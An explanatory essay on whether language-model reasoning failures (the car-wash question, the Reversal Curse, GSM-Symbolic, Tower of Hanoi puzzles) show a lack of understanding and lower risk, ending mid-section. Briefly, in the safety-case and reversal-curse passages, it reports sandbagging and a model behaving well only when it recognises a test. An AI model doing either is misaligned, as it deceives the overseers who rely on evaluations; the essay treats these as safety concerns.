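# Do reasoning failures in language models show a lack of understanding, and do they lower the risk?

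## How a wrong answer could bear on understanding and risk

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if my car needs a wash and the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants the first poster tried advised walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly over repeated trials.

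People often infer from mistakes like this that the model does not understand its subject, since nobody who knew what a car wash was for would leave the car at home. Often they also conclude that a system without understanding is less dangerous than many people fear. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. A model might understand car washes perfectly well and still give the wrong answer, and a computer virus can do damage without understanding anything.

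Most of the examples in this argument come from three studies. "The Reversal Curse" (2023) describes models that learn a fact in one direction and cannot state it in the other. Apple's "GSM-Symbolic" (2024) altered school maths problems, and Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) lengthened puzzles until the models failed.

### Models, prompts and benchmarks

Developers train a language model to predict text. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and answers a prompt by producing one token after another. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses a toy model of the 15 puzzle, the sliding-tile game, to show how learning to predict text can produce a skill. The toy language has 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop that marks the puzzle as solved. Each sentence starts with sixteen tokens that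 describe the scrambled board, then lists the tiles to slide, in order. After those sixteen, predicting the next token amounts to choosing the next move. The "jagged edge" in the title is a common name for uneven capability, where a model is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find easier.

A model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, which normally stay fixed afterwards. It can also draw on the text of a prompt, but only during that exchange. A model that cannot produce a fact from its weights may therefore still use the fact correctly when a user includes it in the prompt.

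A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Developers typically make one by further training a language model on worked examples and on problems whose answers a program can check. The working matters because each extra token gives the model another step of computation.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a set way of marking the answers. If the questions were in the training data, a model can score well from memory, a problem called contamination. To limit contamination, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) published only 112 of their 544 questions.

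Contamination makes a model look better than it is. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) is about the opposite error, underestimating a model, which gets less attention. The paper defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite being competent. Psychologists who test people watch for both problems. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models mostly watch for the first, and treat a bad score as proof that the model lacks competence.

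### How a competent system fails a test

Sometimes a model is marked wrong because the question is ambiguous or has no solution, or because the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen popular benchmarks and found label errors throughout. Kelly and colleagues started their final audit with 251 groups of questions whose lead question most human raters had solved, and discarded 115 of the groups for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar defects. But such defects don't explain every failure, since leading models still failed some elementary maths problems on the benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues had corrected.

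A model can also fail a question because its reply hits the output limit before it reaches an answer. This accounts for only 2% of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the questions are short, but it can account for a large share when the solution itself runs to thousands of tokens. Limiting a model's intermediate reasoning has a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash with almost no intermediate reasoning and then with a lot of it, and its score on their strictest measure rose from 8% to 44.7%, even though the weights were the same.

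A model can also fail to use knowledge it has stored. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the premise with numbers that invite calculation. The best of twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When asked about the underlying point without the task, the models could often supply the common sense they had failed to use. Wu and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in elicitation, not competence. That seems a bit strong, because they mostly probed cases where the model had detected the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so their results are weaker evidence about cases where it detected nothing.

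Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated tries, can greatly change the results. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with a bare prompt and got no correct answers. A prompt that made the model spell out the situation and the task before answering raised accuracy to 85%, and adding a role and details about the user raised it to 100%. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with the structured prompt alone, but only 0% to 30% of the time when the same instructions were placed inside a longer commercial prompt. Researchers call an ability brittle when, as here, it fails after a change that should make no difference.

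Finally, small error rates compound over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a hundred-step task without error only about 37% of the time, even though its accuracy per step stays the same throughout.

Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark to measure the gap between a model's ceiling, the best it can do on a kind of task, and its floor, what it does every time. Each group in the test has four closely related questions, and the model gets four attempts per question. They estimate how often a model gets at least one of the sixteen attempts right (the ceiling) and how often it gets all sixteen right (the floor). Claude Opus 5.5 had a ceiling of 99.3% and a floor of 63%, and it was right 91.2% of the time on a single try.

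Their data also help to distinguish a missing skill from a slip. A model that lacked the skill should fail all the questions in a group together, which mostly did not happen. Gemini 4 Carbon's floor was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% that independent failures would produce. But the failures were not all bad luck, because about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and different models tended to fail the same ones. In one group, 15 of 18 models failed one spatial question but models had hardly any trouble with the other three, so something about that question's wording or picture causes errors in models that otherwise have the skill.

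All these explanations are open to abuse, because "ideal conditions" can be stretched to include a prompt that supplies the reasoning being tested. Li and colleagues check for this by asking the car-wash question again with the hidden requirement removed: someone who only wants to buy a gift card there should walk. This distinguishes a model that tracks the requirement from one that has merely learned to favour the cautious option, since only the first will change its answer. On 100 such pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it did not; for human raters the figures were 96% and 10%. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on an earlier, unpaired test did not improve its ability to tell the two situations apart. Improvement from better prompting is therefore evidence of competence only if it holds up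 under this kind of control.

### Two standards for understanding

Even if every other explanation for a failure has been ruled out, whether it shows a lack of understanding depends on what counts as understanding, and researchers disagree about that.

One standard for understanding is behavioural. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and orderly. For example, a person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual confusions. The paper represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of examples for which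 any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on the whole set must be *f*\*. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, when it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

The main experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means coin-tossing. They also failed 40% of the time when generating new examples and 40% of the time when editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line that did not rhyme, and agreed when asked that it did not rhyme.

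A critic on the forum LessWrong replied, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, that students memorise definitions they cannot apply all the time, and that the study had no human baseline to show otherwise. (The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling, but only the classification rate needed halving.) The missing baseline matters because, under the formal definition, a single misjudged example is enough to make *f* differ from *f*\*, and people misjudge examples too. Kelly and colleagues' raters got about 9% of the final lead questions wrong, although the questions were chosen for being easy, and the reviewers attributed every miss to rater error. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for holding models to a standard of perfection that people do not meet.

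Some later results also cast doubt on the premise that a person who understood would not make this error. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions of technical terms. Every model missed 69 of them. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing part of the definition in its own working and then accepted the incomplete version as correct. The paper attributes such errors to broad knowledge, which fills the gap and hides it. Human experts proofread badly for much the same reason.

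The other standard concerns the process inside the model. It is based on the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about "Blockhead", a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine could behave flawlessly and understand nothing, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system understands. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, into three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms one internal representation that unites many descriptions of a thing. It has understanding of the state of the world when it links such representations into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a compact procedure that generates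 them.

The evidence for the lowest tier is fairly concrete. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern affects the output rather than just occurring alongside it.

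Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single model can contain both sound mechanisms and crude ones, such as verbatim memory and shallow word statistics. On this view, a wrong answer may show only that a crude mechanism handled that question. Millière and Rathkopf describe a small network that had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but leftover memorised answers still interfered with its results. The process standard has its own weakness, because it gives no way to predict which mechanism will handle the next question. A model can contain a sound mechanism and still perform very badly on some questions.

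### What a risk assessment asks

Someone assessing risk starts with a particular harm and works out which abilities it requires, whether the system has them, and whether the system or someone using it would use them to cause that harm. According to the inability argument, the system is safe because it lacks the required abilities, so it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer could make this argument for cyberattacks. They distinguish it from arguments that safeguards would stop a capable system or that a capable system would behave well of its own accord.

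Their template starts with the harm and works down to the evidence. The developer first picks a scenario, for example that a model helps a technically minded amateur find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The easiest scenarios come first; the reasoning is that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then chooses test tasks to represent the scenario, typically exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string, and sets the score at which the amateur would perform like a trained apprentice. If the model stays below that score, the argument holds, provided the tasks were representative and the testers elicited the model's best performance.

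That proviso is hard to meet. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to try better prompts, add tools, build software around the model and train it further on the task, until the silly failures are gone and more effort brings little improvement. Tools alone can change the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but complete real tasks when they supervise a ready-made controller. Testers also have to consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in 2024 models.

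Most of the viral failures on the car-wash question don't meet that requirement, because they came from a bare prompt with no elicitation. Jo's version of the failure disappeared with a few extra instructions. These failures are good evidence of how poorly models can perform in casual use, but an argument that models lack the ability needs evidence of their best performance.

None of the steps in the template mentions understanding, so anyone who argues that a lack of understanding lowers the risk has to add the claim that the harm requires some ability that is impossible without understanding. That claim depends heavily on what "understanding" means. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential kind that people have. Of the two, only a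 lack of functional understanding in itself limits what a system can do, and the task scores already measure that limit.

Unreliability is a stronger reason to think that reasoning failures lower the risk. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time is unlikely to complete a harmful task that takes hundreds of unsupervised steps. The reduction in risk depends on whether errors can be caught and corrected along the way, because an attacker who can check each result and try again needs only one success. Unreliability can also be a hazard itself, for example when a hospital relies on the same model and needs it to be right every time.

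## Tests that change the wording but keep the logic

Much of the evidence that language models are brittle comes from pairs of questions that differ in wording but not in logic. For example, anyone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer both "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" and "Who was the first woman in space?" A model that can answer only one of them is inconsistent, but explaining the inconsistency is much harder than detecting it.

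### Facts recalled in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" can then answer questions that require "B is A". They had GPT-4 invent facts that no model could have seen before, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned existing models (continued their training) on a small set of texts stating these facts. Some facts always appeared with the name first and others with the description first. Each fact came in 30 phrasings, because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model learn a fact.

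For the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model named the right person 96.7% of the time when a new question gave the description. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For the name-first facts, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse.

A model that scores near zero could still have partial knowledge, if it gave the right name a higher probability than other names without producing it. To check this, Berglund and colleagues used the name-first facts to compare the probabilities the model gave to the correct name and to a random one. They found no detectable difference in any of twelve training runs, which covered four sizes of GPT-3. More data and different training settings didn't help, nor did including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts can be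 reversed. Meta's Llama models had the same problem.

But when the fact is in the prompt, the effect disappears. After three worked examples, every GPT-3 model except the smallest reversed the invented facts perfectly, and the smallest was right at least 96% of the time. Berglund and colleagues therefore deny that the cause is a failure to understand deduction, and that seems right.

"The Reversal Curse" only sketches an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", training adjusts its weights to make B more probable after A. This may change the model's internal representation of A to include information about B. But nothing in this step rewards the model for predicting A from B, so its representation of B stays the same. Similarly, a printed phone book contains the name for every listed number, but it is sorted by name, so it is hard to find a name from a number.

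If the sketch is right, the remedy is to make the model predict A from B during training. Developers could add text that states the fact in reverse, or use a training objective that makes the model fill in gaps anywhere in a sentence, so that it has to predict earlier words from later ones. Ordinary training data already contains both orders for famous facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this may hide the effect in models with very large training sets, except for facts that people rarely write down.

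"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on the parents of celebrities. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private people. Llama models not trained this way had the same gap, though, so privacy training probably isn't the main explanation.

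Two of the researchers discovered the effect while working on *Taken out of context* (2023), a safety paper about situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Part of the paper is about what a model can infer from its training data without a reminder in the prompt. The worry is that a model could read about a safety test during training, recognise it when tested, and behave well only during the test.

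The reversal curse limits this ability. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions for how to answer particular questions. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question came before the answer, but less than 7% of the time, which is probably chance, when the answer came first. A model trained on text that gives a safety test's name before its description might likewise fail to recall the name when it encounters something that fits the description. This is only slightly reassuring, because the limit goes away if the training data has both orders or if someone puts the document in the prompt, and it doesn't affect harms that don't depend on this kind of recall.

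### School maths with new names and numbers

The reversal curse is about stored facts, while *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still solve a problem after its surface details changed. The team, mostly at Apple, started with GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template in 50 different ways, and ran the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test on 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with two more conditions, and versions with an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer.

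| Percentage correct | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

New names and numbers barely changed GPT-4o's score and lowered the score of Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, by about four points. Across the models, new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. The versions with two more conditions test something different, because the conditions add steps to the calculation. For instance, a question about the price of a phone call gains a second price cut and a discount on large bills. Phi-3-mini's sharp drop on these versions shows that it can't handle longer problems, which is a weakness but not an inconsistency.

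Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably reproducing reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning. They wrote that a schoolchild who understood the maths wouldn't do better or worse depending on the names in the question.

Some variation, however, is due to chance. If a model has probability *p* of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100*p*(1 − *p*)). For Phi-3-mini, with *p* at 0.85, that is about 3.6 points, so a drop of 4.3 points is unremarkable. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied a significance test to all 25 models. For 21, they found no significant difference between the original questions and the variants. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. When they tested the models as a group,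 they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the variants could require harder arithmetic. In the one template that Apple's paper prints, the original question involves 62 toys, but the variants involve between 100 and 500. They estimated that for one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers alone would reduce the chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is most of the 5.9-point drop that Apple measured for the model across the whole benchmark. For a Llama model, the same change made a difference of less than one point.

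In 2026, another group of researchers re-ran 20 of the open models, all fairly small, with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The group confirmed that the variants have larger numbers across the whole benchmark, and after correcting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. Different models seemed to fail for different reasons. One did as well on the variants as on the originals once the worked examples in its prompt explicitly tracked which number belonged to which object. Another did so when it could write code instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The group found only two cases with no better explanation than patterns copied from the training data.

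In a revised appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their drops aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it every time, not just 85% of the time, whatever the names are, and that someone who doesn't understand it will fail every time. They therefore count any inconsistency as evidence against understanding. The models were inconsistent; Gemma2-9b, for example, got some questions right but failed them when only the names changed.

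This changes the claim from "models do worse on new versions" to "models are not perfectly consistent", which is true but much less damning. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people also vary on such questions, but they believe the variation is extremely small and didn't test any people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence on people from a different task, in which participants answered simple everyday reasoning questions twice. Participants who got a question wrong the first time were considerably more likely to get it wrong the second time, so inattention and random guessing can't fully explain their errors. Various language models also tended to fail the same questions. Repeatable mistakes on easy questions are apparently compatible with ordinary human understanding.

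### The clause about the small kiwis

Apple's test with irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which chance can't explain. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

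Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on questions with an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models by putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, in the prompt. The stronger models they tried hardly improved, though some weaker ones did much better. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lack of improvement as a sign of a deep flaw in how the models reason. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that it might be evidence against pattern matching, because a system good at copying patterns should have found the task easy with eight solutions to copy.

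Another possibility is that the models treated the clause as relevant because it was mentioned at all. People usually mention the size of five kiwis for a reason, so a reader might guess that the small ones don't count. A re-test in March 2026 examined this. Apple hadn't released its irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, which gave them 945 usable questions. On these, the models' scores fell by about as much as in Apple's study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 remove every question where a reasonable reader might think the clause mattered. This left only 117 questions, on which the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by between zero and two points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result is especially informative because the re-test used the version that was current when Apple's paper came out, and GPT-4o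 had lost about 32 points in Apple's test.

In the re-test, a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, so it might have removed the clauses that confuse language models rather than the ones that would confuse a person. A second, more lenient filter kept 36% of the questions and gave the same result, but that filter was also a language model. A panel of human judges would be more convincing.

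Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One question asks what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid last year. It's hard to think of a reading that makes this right. So models were sometimes really confused, though probably less often than the average drop in Apple's study suggests.

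Some newer models are still brittle. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in 14 ways and gave them to eight models. The frontier models held up well. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average across the alterations, and up to 100% on some of them. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of such models depends too much on problems appearing in their usual format. When judging risk, we therefore can't safely assume that a stronger model is as brittle as a weaker one, even if both came out in the same year.

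### Easy questions asked many times

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, the benchmark that tests models on groups of four closely related questions, with four attempts at each question. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues reported that the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, these models got all sixteen attempts in a group right 86% of the time, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so 92.4% of the time.

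If the best models failed about 3% of attempts at random, they would get through sixteen attempts without an error only about 60% of the time. They do much better because many of their errors are repeated failures on the same question. So asking that question again often won't help, but asking a slightly different one usually will. This matters for the inability argument because an attacker who can check the results will get past most failures of this kind by rephrasing the request.

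The failure rates are also higher than they would be for everyday questions, because when building the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. They mostly used older models for this, and 16 of the 18 models in the final results came out after they had finished collecting questions. Even so, a benchmark built this way is a poor way to estimate how common weak spots are, though it is good for finding them.

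As with Apple's variants, scores alone can show that a model is inconsistent but not why. To find the causes, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read and classify the wrong answers. It attributed 73% of them to misperceiving a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, which is reassuring, although both models also took the test.

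Perception errors are poor evidence about reasoning, and extra reasoning does little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of maths and symbol-manipulation question groups it got entirely right fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. For vision, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Human raters showed the opposite pattern, finding the visual candidate questions easiest and making the most mistakes on maths. A question that looks trivial to a person may therefore not be basic for a model.

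About 8% of the wrong answers seem to fit Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation. In these, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after a change to the riddle had made that answer wrong. Another 132 errors, mostly from the smaller models, fit neither explanation. The model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and in 42 of these cases it worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

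## Tests that lengthen the puzzle

A slip does more damage in a long procedure, even a simple one, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with puzzles whose rules stay the same while the solution gets longer. The Apple team included several researchers who had worked on GSM-Symbolic. They published the paper in June and revised it that November, after a lot of criticism.

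### Four puzzles that grow

The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the four puzzles. The player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap ends of a row with a single empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order.

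Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move. It accepted solutions that were longer than necessary, but a single illegal move counted as failure. The study mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3.

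On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early but then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and on large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote out more working, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though they were usually well below their token limit. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

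Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them, since following an algorithm should take much less work than devising one. The result is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode produces the moves directly, than for Checker Jumping. Failure is less surprising there because the pseudocode is a search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so following it could take far more steps than the solution itself.

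"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The study didn't test any people on the puzzles, so it can't show how far a careful person would get when writing out 1,023 moves.

### Lawsen's objections and Apple's replies

The best-known rebuttal appeared the same month. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

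One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so a model with 64,000 tokens can write at most about 6,400 moves. That is enough for twelve disks, which need 4,095 moves, but not for thirteen, which need 8,191. Apple dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks from the revised paper.

But the models were already failing at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move typically comes early, around move 40 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much space they have. In one replication, a model stopped partway through its list of moves, with a remark about not making the answer too long. Misjudging the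 space might explain part of the drop in how much reasoning the models write, but not the illegal moves that a model did write down.

Lawsen's second objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had mistakenly marked models wrong for not finding one. Apple removed those sizes and replied that its main finding still holds because most models already fail at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. That is a fair reply about the collapse, but River Crossing now has very few sizes on which to measure a trend.

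Lawsen also asked the models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical test.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compare it to a maths exam in which a student has to integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a good reply to Lawsen's trial, because a model could write the textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi from memory. But the reply doesn't show that the models lacked the method. A student who explains integration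 correctly and then drops a minus sign late in a long calculation has made a different kind of mistake from one who doesn't know how to start.

### How small errors add up

Small error rates compound in these puzzles as in any long task: at a steady accuracy of *p* per move, the chance of getting all *T* moves right is *p*ᵀ. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. Solving *p*²⁵⁵ = 0.182 gives *p* ≈ 0.993, so an accuracy of about 99.3% per move would be enough to produce that score. The same accuracy would produce these results at other sizes:

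| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that is equally accurate on every move will therefore seem to fail suddenly at around eight or nine disks. With only 25 runs at each puzzle size, a 3% success rate will often show up as zero.

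A small constant error rate would also produce early first errors. At 99.3% accuracy per move, half of all runs on a long puzzle will contain a mistake by about move 100, however many moves remain. The early errors are still good evidence, as Apple argues, that the models are not running out of room.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested whether random sampling causes the collapse. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an unlucky draw can ruin a long answer. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable token, it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not small errors in general, because the most probable token can still be wrong.

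A constant error rate can't fully explain these results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. Even if it solved only 95% of those puzzles, a constant rate would give it about 66% on eight disks, but it scored close to zero. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas a constant rate would put the first mistake in about the same place for both. Nor does a constant rate explain why the models wrote less reasoning near the point where their accuracy collapsed.

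This explanation fits River Crossing least well. The three-pair puzzle has 11 moves, and models tended to fail by the fourth. A model that solved an 11-move puzzle only one time in 25 would be getting each move right about 75% of the time, far below what the same models managed in the Tower of Hanoi. Here the models seem to have had trouble finding the right move at all. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples.

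In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also found that the simple power formula fits badly, and they offer a better one. In their account, a model that reads a long, repetitive text gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore, and these errors build up as the text gets longer. The model outputs a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays close to 100% on short tasks and then drops as tasks get longer, which is roughly the pattern Claude showed.

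They tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disk labels to prevent recall and gave the models a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. Accuracy collapsed as in Apple's study, and their formula fit the curve. They conclude that the collapse comes from an accumulation of small errors, not a failure of reasoning. The formula has two adjustable numbers per model and task, so a good fit is only suggestive. However, it failed completely on one task, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shows that it can't fit every result.

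### Replications and longer tasks

Other researchers have tried to separate the explanations by changing how much a model has to do at once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials for each number of disks, the model still failed with about eight disks or more. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

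Dellibarda Varela and colleagues take this as evidence of a real weakness in reasoning, because the short requests remove any problem with output limits. But a model that gives the solution in pieces must still get every piece right, so accumulated small errors would also produce this result.

Their River Crossing results are more damaging to Apple's interpretation. Once they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for its three-pair puzzle. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are long but simple, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, with every actor always beside their own agent. The hardest puzzle, five pairs with a boat for three, takes far fewer moves but has very few solutions. So difficulty in River Crossing depends mostly on how hard the moves are to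 find, rather than on how many there are, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and asked for the running total as more words came in. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to look up numbers and add them.

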